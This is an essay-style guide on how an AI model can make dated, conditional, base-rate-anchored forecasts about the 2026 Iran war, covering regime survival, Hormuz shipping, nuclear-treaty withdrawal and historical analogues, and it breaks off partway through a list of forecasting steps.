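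Searching during a war turns up many false reports. On 28 February, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 160 children and five staff, according to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) by ASL19, the organization behind the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh. Some social media posts claimed that footage of the attack came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and others blamed a misfired Iranian missile. Factnameh disproved the first claim by tracing key footage to the school. Establishing who fired the missile requires separate evidence, and ASL19 notes that the posts blaming Iran often used unrelated material.

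Many users of the social network X asked its assistant, Grok, what was real. In March, ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) reported that Grok had misidentified the time and place of footage and given different answers in different languages. By 8 April, however, Grok had cited ASL19's fact-checking service, Factnameh, 560 times in 17 languages, and some of those answers were accurate. ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the figures don't show how often Grok was right, but they suggest that an assistant does better when it can find a professional fact-check.

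Other claims were still unresolved in December. Iran claimed daily that ships were hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz, while the US military maintained that the shipping route was clear of mines. Independent monitors struggled to confirm Iran's claims, and some ships reported explosions without knowing whether a mine or a missile had caused them (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). In October, President Trump had accused Iran of inventing attacks to raise the price of oil (CBS News' *Iran War Updates*).

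An assistant should attribute such claims to whoever makes them. It can give more weight to a statement that embarrasses the speaker, such as the US military's preliminary finding on 6 December that another American aircraft had caused the loss of an F-16 two days earlier. It doesn't need to settle every dispute. Shipowners will avoid the strait whether they fear mines or missiles, so a forecast of traffic in 2029 hardly depends on which one hit a particular tanker.

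### The war up to early December 2026

The opening strikes killed dozens of senior Iranian officials and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had ruled for nearly 37 years. The regime stayed firmly in control, according to *Blowback* (2026), an essay collection from Brookings, a Washington research institute. Iran fired on Israel, the Gulf states and American bases, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* recounts that the war had spread to Lebanon and the Gulf within five days.

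A ceasefire that Pakistan mediated took effect on 8 April. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum with Iran. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*, the United States would ease sanctions, and Iran would let ships through the strait without charge for 60 days. Iran soon attacked ships that ignored its rules for passage. The United States restored oil sanctions on 7 July, and the two sides exchanged strikes.

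In mid-August, as the 60 days ran out, Trump ruled out an extension, although the administration had reportedly opened back-channel talks (The Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026)). Also in August, Iran promoted a plan to reopen the strait. Trump rejected a ceasefire proposal in September. ABC News reported that by 23 November the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were repeatedly attacking Saudi oil and transport facilities.

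In early December, talks were stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes but had not returned to the intense fighting of the spring. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and CBS News quoted Trump as saying it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government. The same day, the US military claimed to have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. The strait was therefore partly open.

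A reader who asks about the long run doesn't need all of this. Two sentences might be enough: "As of 4 December 2026, the heavy fighting has stopped but there is no peace agreement, and the United States and Iran are still exchanging strikes. Iran's government has survived, and shipping through Hormuz remains dangerous." Because the answer is dated, someone who reads it in February will know what to check again.

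### What experts expect

Trump has argued that the blockade is choking Iran's economy, and that the United States needs neither more strikes nor a deal. Steven Cook, a Middle East specialist, disagrees in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026). Most Iranians had been badly off for years before the war, Cook writes, and their rulers have shown they will kill protesters to stay in power. Cook thinks Iran has a stronger incentive than ever to build a nuclear weapon, and that the United States faces a strategic defeat unless it can reverse its setbacks. Vali Nasr, an Iran scholar, raises the possibility in *Iran and the Emerging Security Order in the Middle East* (2026) that Tehran will come out of the war with more influence in a region of several competing powers.

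Two expert predictions about the strait also seem to conflict, but one is about who controls it and the other is about the oil market. Edward Fishman, who studies economic warfare, wrote in July for the Council on Foreign Relations that Iran has no intention of restoring free passage. Control of the strait deters attacks, and Iranian officials believe that fees could bring in up to $40 billion a year, about as much as the country's recent oil exports. Samantha Gross and Ryan Beane of Brookings expected the oil market to return to normal some months after the strait opened. Both predictions could come true, because tankers could pay Iran a fee and still deliver the oil.

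Several predictions concern effects outside Iran. Kari Heerman and David Wessel, also in the Brookings collection, warn that passage through important sea routes may come to depend on political relationships. Fiona Hill argues that the wars in Iran and Ukraine show allies the danger of relying on one powerful protector. Farah Pandith, who works on violent extremism, expects Iran's online propaganda to keep attracting recruits even if the fighting ends.

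An assistant should report these arguments as hypotheses, because experts have a poor record on long-term forecasts. Many of the arguments are also too vague to check. "Greater influence" could mean more allies, more trade or more fear among the neighbors, and Nasr could be right about one and wrong about the others.

### An outcome, a date and a comparison

Specifying an outcome and a date turns "Iran will be poorer" into "Iran's economy will be smaller in 2031 than in 2025, after inflation." To say how much of that decline is due to the war, the assistant also needs to estimate how large the economy would have been without it.

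The comparison can make a large difference. Suppose that Iran's economy turns out to be 10% smaller in 2031 than in 2025. The table shows how much of this the war explains under three assumptions about growth without it. (All the figures are invented.)

| Yearly growth without the war | Economy in 2031 without the war (2025 = 100) | Actual economy in 2031 | Loss from the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 106 | 90 | 15% |
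| 0% | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| −1% | 94 | 90 | 4% |

An assistant can estimate the second column by extending the trend from before the war or by looking at similar countries that the war didn't affect. Neither works very well for Iran. Its economy was already unstable, and the loss of Gulf oil affected countries all over the world, so an unaffected one is hard to find.

Forecasts that economists published before 28 February are a better starting point, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened later. But an economist writing in late 2025, a few months after the twelve-day war, may already have allowed for another war, so these forecasts may not fully assume peace.

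The same comparison matters for the regime. Cook points out that Iranians protested in December 2025 and January 2026 to demand change, so the government might have fallen without a war. If it falls in 2029, the war may have caused its fall or delayed it by giving the government a foreign enemy to blame.

### New directions and faster trends

An event can start a change or speed up one that was already under way. Before the war, ships of all countries passed freely through the Strait of Hormuz, and nothing suggests that free passage was gradually disappearing. If Iran is still charging ships in 2036, that will be a change of the first kind.

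Extremist recruitment is closer to an existing trend. Pandith describes the war as worsening a situation that the 2023 Hamas attack on Israel and the war in Gaza had already inflamed.

A war's effect usually lasts longer if it starts a new change than if it speeds up one that was already coming. Suppose that an Asian country was going to halve its imports of Gulf oil by 2045, and the war makes it do so by 2038. The war's effect will look large in 2040 but will have mostly disappeared by 2046, when imports will be about where they would have been anyway. If the country would never have made the cut without the war, the effect can persist or grow. For each change, then, the assistant should ask whether it would have come later without the war, and roughly when. If it would have, the assistant should give an estimate such as "the war will bring the shift forward by five to ten years" rather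 than write "the war will transform Asia's energy supply".

### Sorting the parts by how much anyone can know

Once the assistant has divided the question, it can see that some parts deserve much more confidence than others.

| Kind of change | Example from the Iran war | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Already made | Khamenei is dead, and Iran has shown that it can block the strait | A dated fact |
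| Follows almost mechanically | Countries refill the oil reserves that they used up during the closure | A fairly confident forecast over months |
| Depends on decisions not yet taken | Iran builds a nuclear weapon, or gives up its program in a deal | A separate forecast for each decision |
| Beyond anyone's ability to estimate | One country leads the Gulf in 2046 | A plain admission, and a nearer question that can be answered |

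Changes people have already made can still be undone. The United States eased oil sanctions under the June memorandum and restored them within three weeks. An assistant should treat a policy announcement as a reversible decision, unlike a death, which is permanent.

Most of the answer to the Iran question depends on decisions. *6 Months Into The Iran War*, by Raufoglu for Radio Free Europe, listed four issues that experts thought could shape what came next: economic pressure, diplomacy, shipping, and support from Russia and China. Governments have choices to make on all four.

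An assistant could misuse the last row of the table to avoid difficult questions. Before it declares a question unanswerable, it should look for a part with an earlier date or a narrower outcome. For example, a forecaster can at least begin to estimate whether the US Navy will still have its regional headquarters in Bahrain in 2036.

### Conditional forecasts

When an outcome depends on a decision, the assistant can give a forecast for each possible decision. "If the ceasefire fails, the regime is more likely to fall" is a poor conditional forecast because readers can disagree about whether the ceasefire has failed. By December the two sides had been exchanging strikes for months. One reader would conclude that the ceasefire had already failed, and another that it was holding because the heavy bombing had not resumed.

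A better condition would be "if the United States or Israel bombs Iran on at least 20 days between January and June 2027". Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30% chance of this. It gives the Islamic Republic a 70% chance of surviving until March 2031 if the bombing happens and 85% if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) Its overall forecast must then be

0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 85% = 80.5%.

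The overall figure always lies between the two conditional ones, so an assistant that said 90% overall would be contradicting itself. The reader can also use the conditional forecasts to update. If July 2027 arrives without heavy bombing, the assistant's earlier reasoning implies a figure of about 85%, before any other news is considered. The 70% forecast then can't be scored, because its condition was never met.

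Choosing conditions worth asking about is harder. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for this and tests it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers asked 21 experts and three top forecasters for a probability, and for events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with clear rules for how each would resolve. Such questions can be arranged in sequence, with a branch for each possible answer, to form a tree that leads to the long-term outcome.

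Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two into a measure called value of information. A simplified version is the average distance that a forecast can be expected to move once the answer is known. In the example above, heavy bombing would lower the survival forecast by 10.5 points and its absence would raise it by 4.5:

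0.30 × 10.5 + 0.70 × 4.5 = 6.3 points.

By contrast, an event with a 1% chance of happening that would lower the forecast by 40 points has an expected effect of only about 0.8 points. A dramatic but unlikely event can therefore be a poor indicator, and for a reader following the regime's prospects, renewed bombing is the first thing to watch for.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. That result is statistically significant, but it rests on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, which can't be fully checked until 2030. Even the best question had only about 6% of the greatest possible value, so the forecasters would have learned little about 2100 from any single event. The process took more than 20 interviews, but an assistant can use the basic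 idea without them by asking which two or three events in the next year would change its long-term forecast most.

### Five questions about Iran

These steps could produce the following questions about the war. The third column gives a rough view of what would have happened without the war, and the fourth gives a decision on which to base a conditional forecast.

| Question | Date | Without the war | Decision to watch |
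|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least 80% as many commercial ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz as in the same months of 2025? | January–March 2029 | Almost certainly yes | Whether Iran and the United States agree on rules for passage |
| Will the Islamic Republic, under a supreme leader, still govern Iran? | 1 March 2031 | Probably, though protests had already shaken it | Whether heavy bombing resumes |
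| Will Iran be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty? | 1 March 2031 | Probably | Whether a deal covers the nuclear program |
| Will Iran's economy be smaller than in 2025, after inflation? | Full-year figures for 2031 | Uncertain, so start from pre-war forecasts | Whether the United States lifts the blockade and sanctions |
| Will the US Navy still have its regional headquarters in Bahrain? | 1 March 2036 | Probably | Whether Gulf governments look for other protectors |

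Each question covers only part of what a reader may care about. Bahrain could keep the American headquarters while its neighbors stop relying on American protection. Ships could return to the strait in full numbers but pay Iran for every passage, so the assistant should add a question about fees for someone with a shipping contract to renew.

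## Starting from base rates

Once a question has an outcome and a date, a forecaster can start from the details of the case, which psychologists call the inside view. If the question is whether the Islamic Republic will still govern Iran on 1 March 2031, the details include who commands the Revolutionary Guards (the military force that protects the regime), how much oil Iran can still sell, and how many people would risk another protest. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts by asking how often similar regimes have survived similar shocks, and leaves the details for later.

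The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, according to LessWrong's *Inside outside view*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They also argued that these decision makers' forecasts are too optimistic because they are based on plans and scenarios.

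Kahneman's team expected to finish writing a textbook in about two years. When he asked one member, Seymour Fox, about similar teams, Fox said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though he had just forecast two years himself. The book took eight years. In his account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the comparison a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

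An assistant can easily make the same mistake as Fox. If it searches for news about Iran, it finds thousands of details about Iran and almost nothing about what happened to other regimes.

### The procedure

The forecaster names two or three reference classes the case could belong to, defines the outcome, counts the cases, and adjusts the resulting base rate, giving reasons for each adjustment. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. If we know only which city she lives in, the best guess is the average for women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team, we should adjust upward from that average.

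Koller and Lovallo (2018), in *Bias busters*, dispute the belief, common among companies, that building a reference class takes too long. They give the example of Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer who built a class of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts in 2004 to inform American strategy in Iraq. He did it alone in little more than 36 hours.

An assistant that drafts such a list from memory will probably recall the famous cases, and regimes that collapse become more famous than those that survive. It's better to look for a list that researchers compiled without this question in mind.

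The definition of the outcome can greatly change the count. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on when autocratic regimes began and ended. They found that treating every change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. Counting only transitions to democracy overestimates their survival by 100%, because many autocracies give way to other autocracies. A list of leader changes would include both the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and the Shah's flight in 1979 as the same kind of event, although Egypt's regime survived the first and Iran's monarchy ended with the second.

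### How often regimes outlive their leaders

Ali Khamenei died on 28 February 2026, almost exactly five years before the date in the question, so the most useful base rate is how often a regime is still in power five years after losing its leader.

In 2016 the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They report in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority) that the regime was intact the following year in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, compared with 43% and 32% when autocrats left in other ways.

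Khamenei doesn't fit either class well. His death in an air strike wasn't natural, but ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* notes that the other exits include coups and civil wars. In those cases the leader often falls because the regime is already breaking up, so the 32% partly reflects what drove the leaders out.

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor attribute the stability after natural deaths to the surviving officials, who had chosen to support the leader and would endanger their own privileges by fighting over the succession. Iran's officials were in much the same position after the air strike, so natural deaths seem the closer match.

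Evidence also suggests that killing a leader has effects of its own. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful assassinations with failed attempts, reasoning that luck largely decides whether a bullet hits. Of the 298 attempts on national leaders they found between 1875 and 2004, 59 succeeded. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Most of the attackers acted alone, whereas Khamenei died in a joint attack by two countries that also killed dozens of senior officials. The finding is still a reason not to rely only on base rates from natural deaths.

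One way to combine the classes is to give natural deaths two-thirds of the weight and other exits one-third. These weights are a judgment and can't be calculated from the data.

| Reference class | Intact the next year | Intact after five years | Intact after five years, if intact after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader died of natural causes | 87% | 76% | 87% |
| Leader left in another way | 43% | 32% | 74% |
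| Weighted combination | 72% | 61% | 85% |

In March 2026 the choice of reference class mattered a lot, because the two five-year figures were 44 points apart. Combining them gave Iran's regime a 61% chance. By December the regime had survived nine months, most of the dangerous first year. Among regimes that get through that year, the figures are 13 points apart, and combining them gives 61/72, or 85%. An assistant should therefore be more confident in the regime's survival in December than it was in March, even before it considers any other news.

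Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, offer another class, autocrats outside monarchies who had ruled for at least 20 years and left office after the Cold War. A year after the leader's exit, the same regime was in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31% and a democracy in 24%. They report that the figures barely changed over five years. Khamenei's long rule fits, but only 31% of these leaders died in office. Protests drove out another 24%, so this class has the same defect as the "other exits" above.

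A base rate can help someone who asks whether Iran will become a democracy. That is a separate question from whether the regime will fall, because a new autocracy may replace the old one. When Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked only at leaders who were 65 or older and had concentrated power in their own hands, they found that democracy followed in 8% of cases.

### Adjusting for what is different about Iran

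A fact about Iran justifies adjusting the 76% only if it sets Iran apart from the other cases. Uncertainty about the succession doesn't, because most autocrats avoid naming an heir, and the 76% already reflects that.

Iran's institutions are a reason to raise the estimated chance that the regime survives. After a leader's natural death, 22% of regimes without a strong party or military collapsed, compared with 6% of the rest. Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki argue in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) that Iran's rulers had prepared for the loss of their leader. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards reorganized into 31 provincial commands that could fight independently, and a clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, can appoint a new supreme leader. But they were writing in May, when they already knew that the regime had survived the first months,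 and they discuss a handful of cases instead of counting outcomes across many. Their article is therefore more useful for identifying the regime's strengths than for deciding how many percentage points to add to the estimate.

The regime's origin also favors its survival. Since 1900, autocracies that came out of violent social revolutions, as the Islamic Republic did in 1979, have broken down at about a fifth the yearly rate of other autocracies.

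Other facts suggest a higher risk of instability in Iran. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that recent protests or coups made instability more likely after a leader's death, and Iranians had protested in large numbers just before the war. The US blockade and the exchanges of strikes also continue, and Toprani and Prochnicki add that war wears down officials' commitment to a regime.

The new leader may also be weak. Officials chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba a week after the strike, but *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that his whereabouts were still a mystery in July. In August, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cited Israeli officials who said he was badly wounded, and former intelligence officials who thought the Revolutionary Guards might now dominate key decisions.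 The question is whether the Islamic Republic will govern "under a supreme leader". If the Guards abolished that post and ruled openly, the answer would be no, even though many of the same people would still be in charge.

Suppose the institutions and the revolutionary origin raise the estimate by 5 points, and the war, the protests and the weak succession lower it by 10. The forecast is then 85 + 5 − 10 = 80%. The sizes of these adjustments are also judgments, and another careful forecaster could arrive at 70% or 88%. A forecast of 20% would need much stronger evidence, because it would mean that Iran is very different from nearly all the regimes that survived a similar first year.

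### Small samples

A class of governments that suffered heavy bombing but no invasion would resemble Iran more closely, though it would contain far fewer cases. Suppose an assistant finds 12 such governments, 3 of which fell within five years (these numbers are invented). The base rate is 3/12, or 25%.

With so few cases, forecasters often use the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the count, so the estimate becomes (3 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 29%. The rule matters most when an outcome has never happened. If none of the 12 governments had fallen, the plain count would give a 0% chance of collapse, while the rule would give 1/14, or 7%.

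Either way, 12 cases leave the true rate very uncertain. The table shows how that uncertainty changes when the same 25% comes from more cases. The last column gives the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, if every rate seemed equally likely before the count.

| Cases | Regimes that fell | Rule of succession | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 29% | 9% to 54% |
| 48 | 12 | 26% | 15% to 39% |
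| 300 | 75 | 25% | 20% to 30% |

Even these ranges are too narrow for most political questions, because they are calculated as if each case were independent. Several communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within months of one another in 1989, and each collapse made the next more likely. Six linked collapses like these therefore provide less evidence than six that happened decades apart.

A narrow class therefore matches the question more closely than a broad one but gives a less precise estimate. The 76% survival rate after natural deaths has a plausible range of about 65% to 84%. If the estimated survival rate for the 12 bombed governments is 71%, with a range of 46% to 91%, the two classes are compatible, and the forecaster should give the broad one more weight. If only 2 of the 12 had survived, the forecaster would have good reason to think that bombing changes the odds.

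### From a yearly rate to a long horizon

Researchers often report risks per year. If a regime has a 4% chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.96 to the tenth power, or 66%, so its chance of falling is 34%. Multiplying 4% by ten gives 40%, which is too high because a regime that falls in the third year can't fall again in the seventh. The error grows with the horizon. Over 25 years the correct figure is 64%, while multiplication gives 100%.

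After a shock, the risk rarely stays the same from year to year. Of the regimes whose leaders died naturally, 13% had collapsed by the following year. At that rate, half would have collapsed within five years, but only 24% did, because the risk in the later years averaged 3.3% a year. An assistant that projects the first months of a crisis over a decade will usually predict too much change.

Uncertainty about the rate also affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a regime's yearly risk of collapse is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The chance of collapse within 30 years is 45% if the risk is 2% and 84% if it is 6%, which averages to 65%. Using the average yearly risk of 4% would give 71%, which is too high because the longer a regime lasts, the more likely its yearly risk is to be 2%.

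### How long shocks last

Many long-term questions are about how long an existing effect, such as lower oil exports, will last. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of shock.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied Japanese cities after the Second World War. American bombers had attacked 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Even so, the typical city regained its former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years, though Hiroshima took about 30.

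National economies recover less completely. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used data from 190 countries to trace output after financial and political crises. Output fell roughly 4% to 16% below its earlier path, depending on the kind of crisis. Ten years later, countries had regained less than one percentage point of the loss, except after civil wars, when output partly rebounded.

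These results are compatible. Davis and Weinstein compared cities within one country, and a bombed city can regain its rank even if the whole country stays poorer than it would have been. Cerra and Saxena found that growth resumes after a crisis but output doesn't return to its earlier trend. A 2029 headline that Iran's economy is "recovering" could be accurate even if the war's full economic cost remains.

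Pandemics can have even longer effects. *Longer-Run Economic Consequences of Pandemics* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2022) estimates how major pandemics since the fourteenth century affected the natural rate of interest, which is roughly the return savers get after inflation, ignoring short-term ups and downs. Twenty years after a pandemic, the estimated rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and it took about 40 years to return to normal.

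They found no similar pattern after wars, when rates tended to rise. Their explanation is that wars destroy buildings and machines, which people borrow to replace, whereas pandemics kill workers but leave the machines intact. They warned that COVID-19 might not follow the pattern of earlier pandemics, because it killed mainly older people who had stopped working. Being a pandemic was therefore not a good enough reason to put COVID-19 in the same class.

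The old pattern tends to return when its causes have survived. Japan's bombed cities still had their harbors, plains and rail routes, and their former residents still had reasons to live there. A new pattern can persist if people have spent money on it and would have to pay again to go back. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2011) found that Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt when the country was divided. It stayed in Frankfurt after reunification, even though the reason for the move had gone.

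Both forces apply to the Strait of Hormuz. The oil is still in the Gulf, and the strait is the cheapest way out for most of it, so traffic should largely recover once shipowners and insurers consider the passage safe. But a pipeline that bypasses the strait costs much less to run than to build, so if Gulf states build several while the danger lasts, they will probably keep using them afterward. A forecast for 2036 should therefore depend partly on how much pipeline construction has begun, which someone can check in 2027.

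### The choice of class can decide the answer

Base rates are hard to apply to withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has been in force for more than 50 years and has about 190 members, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. On that record, the chance that a given member leaves within five years is less than one in a thousand. But most members are countries like Denmark, which have no reason to leave.

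A narrower class is treaty members whose nuclear reactors another country has bombed. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and both Iraq and Syria stayed in the treaty. The rule of succession gives a chance of leaving of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, but that figure comes mostly from the two imaginary cases the rule adds.

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, so a forecaster who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the class. Naming the classes before looking up the rates makes this harder, and reporting the lowest and highest results shows the reader how much the choice matters. The estimates can still be informative when they are this far apart, because anyone who puts the chance of Iran leaving at 30% is above both and needs specific evidence, such as a withdrawal bill that Iran's leaders support.

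Tetlock, the psychologist who studied expert forecasts, has discussed the problem of choosing a reference class, using the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but the event could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Tetlock concludes that such classes are useful even for events that seem unique. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and reply that there is never one clearly correct class and that analysts choose by intuition.

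### Rare events and short records

Before 2026, Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz but had never done it. An estimate based only on past crises would have put the chance of a closure at zero.

Short records often miss rare events. An event that happens once a century on average has a 60% chance of not occurring in a given 50 years. Even 79 cases without an outcome are compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. The rule of succession and longer records both help, and a forecaster can also reserve a few percent of the probability for outcomes not seen in any past case.

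The size of an effect is harder to estimate than its frequency. A few of the largest wars and epidemics account for most of the deaths, and a short record probably doesn't include one of them, so its average will usually be too low. An assistant estimating losses should give the typical figure and a separate figure for a bad case, since the average may describe neither.

### Events without precedent

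Narayanan and Kapoor make the more fundamental objection that estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction are too unreliable to guide government policy. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only by pointing to past cases, a trustworthy model of how the event would come about, or a good record of personal judgment.

Forecasters trying to estimate the risk of extinction from AI find no past cases that are similar enough. People have compared AI with the industrial revolution and with the extinction of animal species, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it. Forecasters also lack a trustworthy model. Scientists can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Estimates based on judgment differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting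 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is almost no evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate, so it doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Someone would have to score about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

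This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the risk of nuclear war over Iran is 1% or 0.01%. It matters much less for forecasting whether the regime will survive. About a hundred independent forecasts are usually enough to show whether someone's 80% claims are reliable, and autocracies have lost their leaders often enough for a forecaster to estimate a base rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to public policy, where a government has to justify the burdens it imposes on people who may disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. That would include someone deciding whether to renew a shipping contract.

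One reader, Aryeh Englander, replied in the comments on AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, then nobody can confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. The owner of the shipping contract has a similar problem. He or she has to renew it or let it lapse, and either choice relies on a guess about how safe the strait will be.

An estimate also lets people see a danger growing. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't show that such forecasts are reliable, but anyone following this one had more warning than someone who had heard only that Putin's intentions were unknowable.

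Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. An 80% forecast that starts from 79 past cases deserves more trust than one that starts from a hunch, but the reader can't tell them apart unless the assistant explains where the figure came from.

### When no class is useful

Every war is unprecedented in some respect, so that alone does not rule out using a base rate. No air strike had killed an Iranian supreme leader before, but the record of other autocracies still helped in estimating what would follow.

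An assistant should say that it has no useful reference class if the plausible ones give very different answers and nothing about the case favors one of them, or if the outcome depends on a cause that was absent from every past case. "Which country will lead the Gulf in 2046?" has no usable base rate because people don't agree on what it means to lead a region, so nobody can count how often leadership has changed after a war.

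In these cases the assistant can still describe what might push events one way or the other, as long as it doesn't give a probability that looks as if it came from counting past cases. A narrower question may still have a useful reference class. One example is whether Bahrain will ask the US Navy to leave its headquarters there. The United States has had many overseas bases since 1945, and a forecaster can count how often a host country asked the Americans to leave within ten years of a nearby war.

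## Using historical comparisons

A base rate shows how often an outcome has followed similar events, but not how it came about. To investigate that, a forecaster can compare the present event in detail with a single past event, called a historical analogue.

The Suez Canal closed in 1967 and did not reopen until 1975. Shipowners responded by buying tankers too large for the canal, so much of the oil trade kept going around Africa after it reopened. This effect would not appear in a list of waterway closures and their lengths, and a forecaster who had asked only when the canal would reopen would have missed it. For the Strait of Hormuz, an assistant could similarly ask what exporters and shipowners are now buying that they will keep using once the strait is safe.

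Comparing an unfolding event to a past one is risky because it can suggest that the outcome will be the same. Someone who calls the Iran war "another 1973" is predicting years of expensive oil, often without giving a reason to expect that. People also tend to pick the most recent or dramatic case and not look for others.

Sometimes the past case hasn't ended either. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how US officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, the most similar site they knew of. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. For the same reason, an assistant should be careful about comparing Iran with the war in Ukraine, whose long-term consequences nobody knows yet.

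### How leaders choose comparisons

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send troops to South Vietnam. Khong argued that they used history to work out what kind of problem they faced and which options might succeed, as well as to justify their decisions.

The officials often thought of Korea, where American troops had saved the South but China had entered the war when those troops advanced north. The comparison made intervention in Vietnam look promising. It also made gradual bombing look better, because it seemed less likely to provoke China.

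George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected to the comparison with Korea because South Vietnam lacked the stable government and international support that South Korea had in 1950. He thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. Colleagues replied that France, unlike the United States, had been fighting to keep a colony. That was true, but it had little bearing on whether a foreign army could defeat the guerrillas. People can always find a difference that lets them dismiss an unwelcome case, so the assistant has to ask whether the difference would change the outcome.

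*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) uses Khong's work to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. Decision makers choose cases that superficially resemble the present or come to mind easily. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford) adds that leaders have increasingly chosen comparisons to serve an ideology since the start of the "War on Terror". An assistant that searches for commentary on Iran will find many such comparisons, and their popularity is not evidence that they fit.

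### Listing likenesses and differences

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, sets out a method for catching such mistakes. Someone using it first separates the facts of the present situation from what is unclear and what people presume. They then make separate lists of the similarities and differences between the present and past cases before asking what the past case suggests.

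One example is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and scientists found a virus that they thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford called for vaccinating the whole country. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the program after some recipients developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

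Nobody had found the virus spreading beyond the base, and doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918. A list of differences from 1918 would have included both facts. The comparison was a good reason to make vaccine, but a weaker reason to give it to people before the virus had spread.

Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change the decision, a question that Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, raised at the time. An assistant that asks this about a long-term forecast can give the reader an indicator, which is an observable development, due soon, that would shift the forecast in a stated direction.

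### Testing whether comparisons improve forecasts

Neustadt and May relied on case histories. Green and Armstrong ran an experiment on a simpler method, which they call structured analogies. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases.
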